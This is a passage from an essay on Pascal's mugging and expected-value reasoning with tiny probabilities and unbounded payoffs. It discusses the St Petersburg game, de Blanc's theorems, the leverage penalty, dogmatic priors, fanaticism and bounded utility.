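Finite prizes can also have an infinite expected value when there are infinitely many of them. In the St Petersburg game, a casino tosses a coin until it lands tails and pays 2ⁿ rubles if there were n heads first. The chance of exactly n heads is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so each possible number of heads adds half a ruble:

(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 4) + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …

The sum has no limit, so a gambler who maximizes expected rubles should pay any price to play. Hájek and Jackson say most people wouldn't pay more than $20. Every possible prize is finite, so this gambler would also give back any winnings in exchange for another game.

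One reply is that no casino could pay the larger prizes. If its bank holds 2³⁰ rubles, just over a billion, and it pays out everything after 30 or more heads, the game is worth only 16 rubles. Jeffrey concluded that anyone who offers the unlimited game is lying about the size of the bank.

Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger is harder to dismiss than the casino. Customers can ask to see a casino's money, but the mugger needs only some chance of being able to pay, and a bettor has already allowed for the doubt by assigning that a tiny probability. The offer doesn't have to be made openly either, since anyone can imagine that the next person they meet is secretly making it.

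But the casino has one advantage over the mugger, which is that a fair coin fixes the probabilities of its prizes. The probability that the mugger will pay is Pascal's own judgment, so he can try to choose one that falls fast enough as the promised payoff grows.

### An attempt to make the probability fall

Hiller and Hasan's Pascal puts the chance of getting x days of bliss from the mugger at

1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)).

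This is about one in a billion for one day, and it falls almost in proportion to the promise when x is large. No single promise is worth as much as a millionth of a day. Pascal doesn't know what the mugger will promise, so he gives a probability of 1/2ⁿ to a promise of n days. The expected value of handing over the wallet is then the sum, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, of

n/(2ⁿ × 10⁶ × (n + 1,000)).

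Almost all of this comes from small values of n, for which n + 1,000 is close to 1,000. The sum of n/2ⁿ is 2, so the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of a day. The published dialogue gives 1 × 10⁻⁹, half the correct figure. Pascal should keep his wallet in either case.

The mugger then introduces his Boss. She guarantees that whenever he promises n days, 2ⁿ colleagues will silently make the same promise. Each of them is as likely to deliver as he is, so Pascal has to multiply each term by 2ⁿ. This cancels the 2ⁿ in the denominator and leaves

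n/(10⁶ × (n + 1,000)).

These terms start at about a billionth of a day and rise towards a millionth. They never shrink, so their sum grows without limit. It passes one day, the value of the wallet, after about a million terms. Pascal objects that the story about the colleagues has only a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of being true, but an infinite sum divided by 10¹⁸ is still infinite.

Pascal mistakenly lowered the probability in line with one mugger's promise, although the total on offer was 2ⁿ times larger. He then tries a probability of 1/(10⁶ × (2ˣ + 1,000)), and the sum comes to about 5 × 10⁻⁸ of a day. The mugger complains that this is ad hoc, since Pascal chose the new function only to keep his wallet. The Boss could also bring 4ⁿ colleagues, which would make the sum diverge again. Hiller and Hasan's own solution appeals to equally likely rewards for refusing.

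### De Blanc's theorems

Pascal could go on choosing steeper functions, but the mathematician Peter de Blanc showed that a large class of priors can never fall fast enough. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that feeds a number into an unknown environment and gets a number back. The agent's utility depends on the number it gets back. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

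- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits the results it has seen so far.
- A computer can calculate, from an environment's program, some positive number that its probability is at least as great as. It needn't be able to calculate the probability itself.
- Utility has no limit in size, and a computer can calculate a lower bound on its size that also has no limit.

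The universal distribution meets the first two conditions. The theorem is that the expected utility of any input the agent has not yet tried does not converge.

The proof depends on finding environments whose utility grows faster than their probability shrinks. If all programs are numbered, B(j) is the largest output for the input in question among those of the first j programs that finish. B is related to the Busy Beaver numbers, which measure the most that programs of a given size can do before stopping.

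1. No computable function f can keep up with B. If one did, somebody could write a program that looks up its own place in the list, m, and outputs f(m) + 1. B(m) would have to be at least that large, so f would have fallen behind. A small adjustment shows that B overtakes f infinitely often.
2. For each j, take the program that produced B(j) and use it to build an environment. The new environment repeats everything the agent has seen so far, then returns a number whose utility is at least B(j) in size.
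3. The method of building these environments is mechanical, so a computer can calculate a minimum probability for each. One divided by that minimum is a computable function, and B overtakes it infinitely often.
4. Each time it does, the environment's probability multiplied by the size of its utility is at least one.

The expected utility is a sum with one term for each environment. A sum can converge to a finite total only if its terms shrink towards zero. Infinitely many of these terms have an absolute value of at least 1, so the expected utility does not converge.

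*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends this to an agent that keeps acting and observing, and whose utility depends on everything it will ever perceive. If utility has no upper limit that a computer could find, in a sense the paper defines precisely, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, every policy's expected utility is undefined, because the sum contains infinitely many enormous gains and infinitely many enormous losses.

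This brings back the problem that finite payoffs were supposed to avoid. The inequality (p − q)V > c covers one size of payoff at a time, and it may well favor complying for a single large V. But an agent who adds up every computable possibility finds that complying, refusing and even ordinary acts such as carrying an umbrella all have an infinite or undefined value. The calculation then gives the agent no reason to obey the simulator, or to do anything else.

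### What the theorems leave open

According to LessWrong's article on Pascal's mugging, people sometimes misread de Blanc's result as proof that no agent with unbounded utility can be consistent, which nobody has demonstrated. De Blanc lists several ways an agent could fall outside the theorems' assumptions. The agent could care about something other than its own perceptions, as people care about their families and not just about seeing them. His 2009 result wouldn't apply then, though a similar one might. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses, have a utility function that no computer can calculate, or have bounded utility.

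An agent could also avoid the 2007 theorem's conclusion by violating its second assumption. It could divide each hypothesis's probability by the size of the predicted payoff, as the leverage penalty does for the number of people affected. No computer could then calculate a minimum probability for every hypothesis from its program, because some short programs produce payoffs larger than any computable function would allow for.

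Unbounded utility is harmless if the extremes are unlikely enough. Suppose the St Petersburg casino pays n rubles for n heads instead of 2ⁿ. The prize still has no limit, but the game has an expected value of exactly one ruble. A comment on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* makes the general point that the trouble comes from combining a utility function with probabilities that don't shrink fast enough. If an agent's gambles all have finite expected values, any mixture of finitely many of them does too, and the values stay finite when the agent learns something it had thought possible.

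The post itself, *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, is more pessimistic. It argues that unbounded utility probably leads to abandoning probability as a way to represent uncertainty, or at least as a basis for decisions. The disagreement is about which gambles an agent should be able to evaluate. If an agent assigns even a one in a trillion chance that someone is really running the original St Petersburg game, all its options have infinite expected value. To keep those values finite, it has to assign the game a probability of exactly zero, which is hard to justify for something that seems possible.

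### Utility functions for universal agents

AIXI, the idealised agent that Leike and Hutter studied, avoids these sums because its rewards lie between fixed limits. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces those rewards with a utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and observations. It shows that a best policy exists if the utility function is *continuous*, which here means that as any endless history unfolds, the gap between the highest and lowest utilities still possible shrinks towards zero.

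Wyeth and Hutter's histories consist of symbols from a finite list. By a standard mathematical result, any continuous function on such histories has a highest and a lowest value. Wyeth and Hutter's guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent for whom V is unbounded.

A ceiling on utility also doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent can claim a reward once, and claiming it at step t earns 1 − 1/t. Claiming at step 2 earns 0.5 and at step 100 earns 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. There is no best policy even though utility never exceeds one, because however long the agent has waited, its final utility could still be zero or almost one. A simulator that gives larger rewards for later acts of kindness would create the same problem, even with a modest maximum reward.

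Wyeth and Hutter also examine what happens when some of the agent's hypotheses stop making predictions. Many researchers interpret this as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as complete ignorance about what comes next. One way to calculate with that ignorance is to assume the worst possible continuation. Their agent's utility can't fall below zero, so the worst continuation has a definite value. If punishments had no limit, any chance of the predictions stopping could give every policy a value of minus infinity.

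### Infinite totals in a multiverse

In the calculations so far, most of the payoffs will never happen. If Tegmark's multiverse exists, all of them happen somewhere, and an altruist who wants to increase the total amount of happiness has a new problem. If the total is already infinite, it will still be infinite after she feeds a beggar or persuades a simulator to give a million copies a happy afterlife.

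Taking an average doesn't help. In one of his reformulations of Pascal's wager, Hájek compares lives by their average happiness over infinite time. Heaven then has an average of one, and life before death adds nothing, because a finite number of years divided by an infinite number is zero. Similarly, saving a thousand people doesn't change an average over infinitely many people.

The altruist could ignore the total and count only what an act changes. This works for feeding a beggar, which adds one meal whatever is happening elsewhere. It fails for the wager, because the same choice affects copies in infinitely many universes, and infinitely many simulators reward it while infinitely many others punish it. Suppose each reward is worth +1 and each punishment −1:

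- If the altruist lists rewards and punishments alternately, the running total moves between 1 and 0.
- If the list has two rewards for each punishment, the total rises forever.
- If it has two punishments for each reward, the total falls forever.

All three lists can contain the same universes. Unlike events within one universe, which are ordered in time, separate universes have no natural order, so none of these lists is more correct than the others.

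Weighting the universes with a measure makes the expected value of an act independent of the order in which they are listed. If universes with simulators that reward the act have a combined weight of 0.02, those with simulators that punish it have 0.01, and the reward and punishment are worth V and −V, the act's expected value is (0.02 − 0.01)V.

The drawback is that happiness counts for less in some universes than in others. Suppose a universe's weight is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the number of bits needed to describe it. If a universe takes ten more bits to describe than ours, a thousand people there count for slightly less than one person here, although they feel as much as we do. Alexander could say that the simpler universe exists more, but an altruist who doesn't know what it means to exist more will find it difficult to justify giving the thousand people so little weight.

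A measure also doesn't guarantee a finite total. Suppose the nth universe has a weight of 1/2ⁿ and contains 2ⁿ happy people. Each universe then adds one to the weighted total, which grows without limit. This is the St Petersburg game with universes in place of coin tosses. Larger populations make the total grow even faster, and a very short program can specify a universe with 3^^^3 inhabitants.

One could divide each universe's weight equally among its inhabitants, so that a larger population doesn't make a universe count for more. But then giving everyone in a crowded universe a happy afterlife is worth no more than giving one to the only resident of a universe with the same weight. Dividing the weight also doesn't limit V, because a simulator can still give one person any number of happy days.

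## Responses that change the probabilities

Someone who maximizes expected utility can justify refusing an unlimited reward only by the values of the probabilities p and q. One response is that p and q are equal, so (p − q)V is zero whatever V is. Another is that they shrink as V grows.

### Many gods

The claim of equality comes from the *many-gods objection* to Pascal's original wager. Pascal's reasoning works equally well for any god who rewards worshippers and for a god who rewards non-worshippers. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky mentions a "Professor God" who places only atheists in heaven. If this god has any chance of existing, atheism also has infinite expected utility.

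Any chance of an infinite reward, however small, has the same infinite expected utility, so belief has no advantage even if Pascal's God is far more probable than Professor God.

Finite payoffs require much more. A simulator that rewards people for refusing counts toward q, because it makes refusing better by V. Suppose p is 10⁻²⁰ and q is smaller by one part in ten billion. The difference is 10⁻³⁰, so if V is 10⁴⁰ happy days, complying has an expected gain of 10¹⁰ days, or about 27 million years. Sacrificing one day would be worthwhile unless p and q agreed to within one part in 10²⁰.

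If q were slightly larger than p, the person should refuse, but by the same reasoning they should then give up almost anything for the chance to keep refusing.

### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan apply the objection to finite rewards. Late in their dialogue, a stranger in the alley asks the mugger to suppose that Pascal turns down 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss, and that one of the mugger's friends then gives him the same number of days because he turned them down. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he has insisted throughout that anything possible must have a probability above zero.

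On this account, the mugger tricks Pascal by drawing his attention to the fantastic things that might happen if he pays, and Pascal forgets the equally fantastic things that might happen if he doesn't. For example, the wallet might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if Pascal hands it over, or in Pascal's own sink if he keeps it.

Hiller and Hasan's symmetry condition requires that each remote outcome of paying be paired with a remote outcome of not paying that has the same probability and value. Pascal can then ignore both sets, but he can't ignore small probabilities in general. He still counts the slight harm that his car's emissions may do, because harm is more likely than benefit. He also steps back from the mugger, who might knock him out. The mugger points out that one can divide this danger into quadrillionths of a second, each with a tiny chance of a blow. But stepping back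 lowers all of those chances, and nothing offsets this.

The pairing also has to include every outcome on both sides. Suppose paying and refusing each have infinitely many remote outcomes, and each outcome adds one day to the expected value. We can pair every outcome of paying with a different outcome of refusing and use them all, or we can use only every second outcome of refusing and leave infinitely many unpaired. A one-to-one pairing therefore proves that the totals are equal only when the totals are finite, and with unbounded payoffs they may not be.

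The stranger admits that some outcomes may in fact be more likely than their partners, and that if the totals differ, perhaps Pascal should take the offer. His argument depends on Pascal having no reason to think the totals differ.

### What a promise is worth

The mugger's word is one possible reason for Pascal to expect that paying will prevent suffering rather than cause it. A reader of *Pascal's Mugging* thought it made no difference. Typing QWERTYUIOP might also cause vast suffering in some world outside ours, but it might equally prevent it, so nobody hesitates to type it. Another reader answered that the mugger has told us which way his threat runs, and that people keep their word more often than chance. The reply was that a being from outside the Matrix isn't a person in the ordinary sense, and that if the mugger isn't from outside the Matrix, he has opened with a lie told for profit.

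Hiller and Hasan go further and treat the demand as evidence that the mugger is lying. Someone who could hand out quadrillions of days of bliss would be much less likely than a fraud to demand a wallet.

This is a good reason to think that the mugger has no powers, but it doesn't balance the probabilities. Suppose the hypotheses that he has powers and rewards payment, and that he has powers and rewards refusal, each start with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and his interest in a wallet lowers both to 10⁻²³. If his promise is even 1 per cent likelier to come from a being who means it than from one who means the reverse, the probabilities differ by 10⁻²⁵. With V at 10⁴⁰ days, that difference is still worth 10¹⁵ days. Pascal could add that other beings, who never ask for wallets, might reward him for refusing. If their probability is high enough, q exceeds p and he should refuse, but he would then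 be refusing because the probabilities are unbalanced.

Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) rejects the idea of an exact balance. Even if the prior probabilities of the mugger saving people and killing them were equal to many decimal places, he would not be exactly as likely to say "save" in both cases. Nothing in the mathematics requires the remaining difference to be zero, so the calculating AI that Yudkowsky worried about would act on it.

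### Simulators who say nothing

A distant superintelligence makes no promises to anyone here, which removes that source of imbalance, but others remain. Simulators may share some aims more often than the opposite ones, for instance because species that learned to cooperate are more likely to build superintelligences than species that didn't. If 51 per cent of the simulators who care about beggars reward kindness and 49 per cent punish it, and the chance that any such simulator is watching is 10⁻²⁰, then p − q is 2 × 10⁻²². With a reward of 10⁴⁰ days, that difference is worth 2 × 10¹⁸ days.

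Alexander's moral pact would also make simulators more likely to favour goodness than to oppose it. The earlier figure for the chance that simulators exist and can model and reach us was 0.0025. If all their other aims cancel and the pact adds one in a million to the chance that they favour goodness, the break-even reward for giving up a day is 400 million days, or about 1.1 million years. A critic can suppose an opposite pact to cancel it, but needs a reason to think the two are equally likely, and merely describing the opposite pact doesn't provide one.

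A simulating superintelligence that dislikes extortion, or whose rivals practise it, might reward everyone who refuses to give in, to make extortion less profitable. Symmetry here depends on payoffs as well as probabilities, so simulators who reward refusal could be half as common as those who reward compliance and still cancel them out if their rewards were twice as large. But an extorter gains the act it wants, while its opponent gains only a weaker rival, so there is no obvious reason for the two to devote equal resources to rewards.

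Parabalt, a forum user with a background in physics, argues that infinitely many aliens would reward people for resisting such extortion and infinitely many others would simulate their lives without changing anything. Nobody knows the ratios, so it would be a guess to say that one group is more common or that they are equal, and Parabalt doesn't conclude that they cancel out. Parabalt therefore advises against acting on scenarios about which we are absolutely ignorant.

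This is more careful than most versions of the objection. However, Parabalt makes the same kind of guess about Pascal's original wager, giving equal weight to gods who reward everyone, gods who torture everyone and no god at all. Those gods don't affect the choice anyway, because they treat everyone the same whatever people do.

### Balance and ignorance

Knowing that p equals q is different from having no idea which is larger. Someone could know it from a proof, for example that swapping "comply" and "refuse" in a simulator's program never changes the program's weight on the correct reference machine. Someone with such a proof should keep their day, because complying would use it up and gain nothing on average. No promise, however large, would change this, and thinking further about simulators wouldn't be worthwhile either.

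Now suppose that someone doesn't know whether p or q is larger, and thinks p − q is equally likely to be +10⁻³⁰ or −10⁻³⁰. The average is zero, so if she has to choose at once, she should keep her day too. But suppose that V is 10⁴⁰ days and she could find out which is larger before choosing.

- If p is larger, she complies and gains 10¹⁰ days, less the one she gives up.
- If q is larger, she refuses and loses nothing.

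Finding out is therefore worth about 5 × 10⁹ days to her. A course of study with only a one in a million chance of telling her the answer would still be worth 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. A slight hint would also be enough to make her act. If it raised her confidence that p is larger from 50 to 51 per cent, complying would have an expected value of 200 million days. Because she doesn't know the answer, she can refuse today, but she also has an overwhelming reason to spend her life studying simulators, which is another Pascalian wager.

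She might use a range of probabilities instead of even odds, but as in the volunteering example, that can permit her to comply as well as to refuse. Parabalt's advice to leave the matter out of her decisions is stronger, and it requires a rule of choice as well as an estimate of the odds.

Cancellation works for someone who can show that the probabilities are equal. Nobody has shown it for distant simulators.

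### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested making the probability depend on the size of the claim. Very few people can ever decide the fate of a great many others, so a person should start by thinking it unlikely that they are one of those few. Yudkowsky called this a *leverage penalty*. A claim that you can affect n people should have a prior probability of about 1/n.

*Pascal's Muggle* allows that up to ten people may share responsibility for an event, and that up to ten events may settle one person's fate. At most 100 people can therefore be responsible for any one person. Across a population of N people, that makes at most 100N cases of responsibility, and anyone responsible for n people accounts for n of them. So at most 100N/n people can have that much responsibility, and a randomly chosen person has at most a 100/n chance of being one of them. The factor of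 100 makes little difference when n is enormous.

Evidence can raise this probability. Let L be the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which measures its strength. When n is much larger than L, the probability after seeing the evidence is about L/n. Multiplying by n gives an expected number of about L, however large n is. For example, if L is 1,000,000, the expected number is about 1,000,000.

| People you can supposedly affect (n) | Prior (1/n) | Probability after the evidence | Expected number affected |
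|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻³ | 0.999 | 999 |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 500,000 |
| 1 trillion | 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻⁶ | about 1 million |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | about 10⁻⁹⁴ | about 1 million |

The mugger now gains nothing by naming a bigger number. To be worth listening to, he has to produce better evidence.

Counting frauds gives the same result. Suppose that a trillion people exist and that one in a million of them meets a fake as convincing as your mugger. A million people then meet fakes and one meets the real mugger, so your chance of being that one is about one in a million. The real mugger affects a trillion people, so the expected number affected is about a million. If there were a thousand times as many people, there would also be a thousand times as many victims of fraud, so your chance of having met the real mugger would be a thousand times smaller and the expected number would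 stay the same.

A mugger could try to avoid this penalty by claiming that none of the people in his simulations ever meets anyone like him. Someone who counts only people with the same evidence as themselves would then apply no penalty, but someone who thinks of themselves as a random member of the whole population, as Hanson's argument assumes, would still apply one.

The leverage penalty isn't enough by itself. If the probability is exactly 1/n and the only evidence is the mugger's word, paying five dollars saves one life on average, so paying still looks worthwhile. Yudkowsky imagines a customer who haggles until the mugger agrees to save n/500 people for a penny. The total expected lives would also be infinite, because a claim about n people adds one, a claim about n + 1 adds another, and so on. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity.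 A hypothesis of complexity K then adds about 2⁻ᴷ × (1/n) × n = 2⁻ᴷ to the expected number of people affected. These weights can't add up to more than one, so the sum converges. This improves on the universal distribution without a leverage penalty, which gave sums that didn't converge.

### Pascal's Muggle

In the Harry Potter novels, a Muggle is a person without magic, and most Muggles never notice it. Yudkowsky used the word for someone who gives a hypothesis such a small prior probability that no evidence could ever change their mind.

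In his story, the mugger offers to save a googolplex of people (10 to the power of a googol, where a googol is 10¹⁰⁰) for five dollars. The Muggle gives this a probability of one in a googolplex and refuses. A gap then opens in the sky, showing an image of the mugger at a keyboard. The Muggle still refuses. He is willing to believe that the mugger controls the simulation, but not that five dollars will save a googolplex of people, because overcoming a prior that low would take about a googol bits of evidence.

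Nobody could collect evidence that favors a hypothesis by a googolplex to one. Yudkowsky supposes that a person takes in a megabit of sensory data every second for a century, and that each bit has at least a one in a trillion chance of being wrong. He estimates that this evidence could favor a hypothesis by at most 10 to the power of 10²⁶ to one, and probably by much less, which is far short of a googolplex to one. The chance that the Muggle's neurons have rearranged themselves to fake the whole scene is also greater than one in a googolplex.

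A few days later, a colleague at the Muggle's physics institute shows him some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. He works out that if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to run a googolplex of people. Everyone alive today would then help decide whether those people ever exist, so he tells her the equations must be wrong.

The second half of the story is more damaging than the first. Stubbornness about muggers is tolerable, but a prior that leads us to reject well-tested physics because the future would be too large makes the answer to a question about dark energy depend on the value of an outcome.

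Hanson's penalty, properly applied, still never lets the Muggle believe the mugger, but it does change what he does. The portal is at least a billion times likelier if the mugger is telling the truth, so paying five dollars now saves a billion people on average. A Muggle who acts on this calculation pays, even though he remains practically certain that he is being cheated. He would not pay under a steeper penalty. If the prior were 1/n², evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000,000 for a claim about a trillion people would leave an expected one-millionth of a person saved, and the Muggle would do less the more people were really at stake.

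Yudkowsky found this reasoning "a bit suspicious", and he disliked the idea of paying someone while assigning their claim a probability of a billion divided by 3^^^3. He expected that if the sky opened, he would decide that his prior had been wrong. A person with well-calibrated beliefs should hardly ever see ten-billion-to-one evidence for something they had dismissed, so when they do, they should ask where their calculation went wrong.

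The mugger has a good answer to this. If evidence of strength R would persuade you, your prior must already be at least about 1/R. Suppose that seeing a portal would be evidence of strength one billion, and would persuade you that the mugger can save 10¹⁰⁰ people. Your probability before seeing it was then around one in a billion, which made the offer worth about 10⁹¹ lives, and you should have paid at once. Yudkowsky admitted that his position was logically incoherent, but argued that people can't work out all the consequences of their beliefs, and may discover from real evidence, though not from imagined evidence, that they had set a prior badly. This is sensible advice for a person, but he left open the problem of what prior to build into a machine.

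### When the penalty is easy to overcome

Yudkowsky argued that the penalty still allows people to believe that they live at an important time. Suppose the galaxies within our reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that what happens to them depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have lived on Earth. The prior probability of being one of these humans is about 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. A person's eyes send the brain about a megabit every second, so looking around the room provides enough evidence, provided that only people on Earth have experiences like yours.

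Whether you should believe you have great influence depends on whether your experiences are as rare as that influence. In ordinary physics they can be, since 10⁸⁰ is small compared with the numbers muggers cite. But if advanced civilizations run 10²⁰ simulations of your room for every original, looking around leaves you with only a one in 10²⁰ chance of being the original, and your expected influence on the galaxies shrinks accordingly. The possibility that you are a copy therefore weakens the case that you have great influence over the original world, though it strengthens the case for listening to simulators.

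### Refusing for other reasons

In 2017, *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* called the leverage penalty "a crude hack". It argued that people had adjusted the probabilities because they took the utility function as given and didn't want to pay muggers. It gave a better reason for not paying, which is that a policy of paying creates muggers. Robbers carry guns because people hand over money at gunpoint, and they would carry bananas if people handed over money for those too. It supported paying once the mugger opens a portal in the sky, because a fraud couldn't produce one for less than five dollars, and a being who could would have easier ways to get money.

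This explains why most people would refuse before the portal and pay after it. But as a commenter objected, bananas and frauds concern the ordinary world. If a real Matrix Lord has a probability much larger than one in a googolplex, the googolplex of lives outweighs any number of dollars lost to frauds. The author replied that the policy also affects similar agents in other worlds, including the people in the simulations, who can't all be offered the chance to save everyone else. The author also said that before a mugger appears, the probability of a real one may be that low. The first reply uses the same counting argument as Hanson, and the second accepts the tiny prior that the leverage penalty was meant to provide, so policy may explain much of our reluctance to pay, but it doesn't replace the penalty.

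### Dogmatic disbelief

If some such prior is unavoidable, one might just adopt it. The forum post *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends a prior that falls in proportion to the size of the effect an act might have, and assigns probability zero to infinite effects. Philosophers tend to call this view dogmatic and not discuss it further.

The proposal still allows people to act on many long shots. If N people vote in a close election, one vote has about a 1/N chance of changing the result, and the result affects about N people, so voting can still be worthwhile. A dogmatic person will accept a good reason for thinking that an act has a particular small chance of doing enormous good, but not the argument that the chance can't be all that small because nobody can rule it out. Every version of the simulator wager relies on that argument at some point.

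The obvious objection is that this is motivated reasoning. People should decide what is true before they decide what to do, but here they disbelieve something because they dislike what would follow from it. Defenders have tried to justify the prior in several ways.

*Pascal's mugging and Bayes* argues from the rules of probability alone. The probabilities of all the possible numbers of victims must add up to one, so if they fall steadily as the number N rises, they must fall faster than 1/N. The probability of 3^^^3 victims must then be far below 1/3^^^3. The argument is valid, but the probabilities needn't fall steadily. Under the universal distribution, 3^^^3 gets far more weight than most smaller numbers, because a short program can specify it. Even if the probabilities do fall faster than 1/N, the expected number of victims can still be infinite. For example, probabilities proportional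 to 1/N² add up to a finite total, but multiplying each by N gives terms proportional to 1/N, whose sum has no limit.

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested basing the probabilities on experience. Someone might learn from life that the values of their actions follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of one. An act worth more than 10 then has a probability of about one in 10²³, and for larger values the probability falls much faster than the payoff rises, so the mugger's promises can be ignored. But ordinary life is a poor guide to events unlike anything in it, and a scientist who relied on this curve would need an astronomical amount of evidence before believing that a vaccine could do a hundred times as much good as a typical good act. Karnofsky also allowed a curve with a longer tail, which makes large successes more probable.

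The post itself makes the dogmatic prior a starting assumption instead of taking either route, and compares it with Occam's razor. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 times in a row. Someone who began by treating every sequence of 100 tosses as equally likely must still give the next toss a one-half chance of heads, because the two sequences that remain are equally likely. To learn anything from the 99 heads, they have to assume at the start that simple patterns are more probable. Nobody can justify that assumption from experience without already making it, and people accept it because they couldn't manage without it. The post argues that we can accept the dogmatic prior for the same reason.

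A commenter replied that many other assumptions would let us learn just as well. For example, we could prefer simple hypotheses but make an exception for one elaborate hypothesis we happened to like. If usefulness is the only test, it gives us no reason to choose Occam's razor over these alternatives. The author had no good answer. The difficulty is greater for the dogmatic prior, since we can learn physics well without it, and the Muggle learned less physics because he had something like it.

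The author also suggested that subjective probabilities may mean little apart from decisions. On this view, someone who gives the infinite reward a probability of zero is announcing that they won't be manipulated by it, without claiming that it is inconceivable. This answers the charge of overconfidence, but a person who says "I assign it zero" and means "I won't act on it" has changed their decision rule while still describing it as a probability.

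### Rewards paid to oneself

Hanson's argument concerns one person who decides the fate of many. It applies to Yudkowsky's original mugger, who threatens 3^^^^3 strangers, but it fits the distant superintelligence badly.

Suppose a simulator makes a million copies of Dave and rewards each copy that complies. Each copy that benefits also makes the choice, so there are as many deciders as beneficiaries. Nobody is in an unusual position, and there is nothing to penalise. The same would be true of 10⁴⁰ copies, since each would have leverage only over agents who choose exactly as it does.

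The penalty applies even less well to a reward for one person. Bostrom's mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days, but this affects only one person. Yudkowsky suggested counting points in a network of causes instead of people, and one could similarly count days. If Pascal is going to live 10⁴⁰ days, and one of them determines how all the others go, a randomly chosen day has a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of being that one. The penalty would then cancel the payoff as before.

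But Pascal has no reason to regard today as a random day from his whole life. He remembers no afterlife, and he would remember it on nearly all of the 10⁴⁰ days. In the case of strangers, the penalty was supported by the fact that many people in a large enough population would meet convincing frauds. A long afterlife doesn't similarly add more occasions on which Pascal has to decide whether to hand over his wallet.

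A simulator could offer a single moment 10⁴⁰ times as good as an ordinary happy day, so that the value of the offer doesn't depend on the number of people or days involved. Only a prior that falls with the value of the outcome would discount this offer, and Hanson's reasons don't support such a prior because they concern how many people can hold positions of influence.

The dogmatic prior does cover this case. In the example of giving up a day to volunteer, p − q was 0.000025. If that was the difference for a reward of one happy day, and p and q are both inversely proportional to V, then the expected gain is 0.000025 of a happy day however great the reward. That is about two seconds, so the person should stay at home.

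## Responses that change the decision rule

A person who can't justify lowering p can still refuse the wager by rejecting its decision rule, which is to maximize expected utility with no upper limit on utility. Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, shows why every alternative has drawbacks.

### The devil's trades

In one of Kosonen's examples, you have a year left to live when the devil offers you ten happy years instead, with probability 0.999. Otherwise you die at once. You accept, and he offers further trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

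| Trades made | Happy years | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Anyone who makes all 50,000 trades will almost certainly die that night, even though each trade looks favourable. If they had stopped after ten, they would have had a 99 per cent chance of ten billion happy years.

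The story comes from the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They prove that every way of ranking gambles like these has at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Fanaticism**, which they call recklessness. Any sure good, however large, is worse than some tiny probability of a sufficiently large good.
- **Timidity.** Sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight drop in its probability. This holds however strictly one defines "slight".
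- **Intransitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof uses the devil's method, starting with any sure good. Someone who is never timid will always prefer some larger good at a slightly lower probability, so a finite number of trades can bring the probability below any level you choose. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the original sure good, so someone who is never timid must be fanatical.

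The devil can still exploit someone who gives up transitivity. A person who prefers each ticket to the one before still makes all the trades. If they also prefer the first ticket to the last, they will give up a happy minute to get the first one back, and the devil can start again. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set aside the option of giving up transitivity, and the main responses to the simulator wager are either timid or fanatical.

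### Bounded utility

The most natural reason to refuse one of the devil's trades is that the ticket you hold is already almost as good as a ticket can be. *Bounded utility* is a scale of value with a ceiling that no outcome exceeds. Let B be the ceiling, measured in happy days, and let the utility of x happy days be

u(x) = Bx/(x + B).

One happy day is then worth almost exactly 1 if B is large, B happy days are worth half of B, and no number of days is worth B. If punishments follow the same curve downwards, the wager's condition becomes

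(p − q)u(V) > c.

Since u(V) is always less than B, no reward can justify the act unless p − q is greater than c/B.

Suppose the ceiling B is a million happy days, or about 2,700 years. Bostrom's mugger has a one in 10 quadrillion chance of paying, so his offer is worth less than a ten-billionth of a day whatever he promises, and Pascal keeps his wallet. With the same ceiling, you sensibly stop after seven of the devil's trades, with a 99.3 per cent chance of ten million happy years.

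A person who is cautious about risk still needs a ceiling on utility. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which Beckstead and Thomas discuss, a cautious person gives a prize less weight than its probability. They might, for example, square the probability, so that a one in a trillion chance counts as one in 10²⁴. But a prize with a trillion times the utility makes up for that.

A ceiling protects people only when p − q is tiny. In the example of giving up a day to volunteer, p − q was 0.000025, and the break-even reward was 40,000 happy days. A ceiling of a million days raises the break-even reward to about 41,700, only four or five years more. A reward close to that ceiling would have an expected value of 25 days, so volunteering would still be worth the day it takes. To make volunteering pointless at those odds, the ceiling would have to be 40,000 days or lower. A person with that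 ceiling would rather have a happy century for certain than an even chance of a happy millennium.

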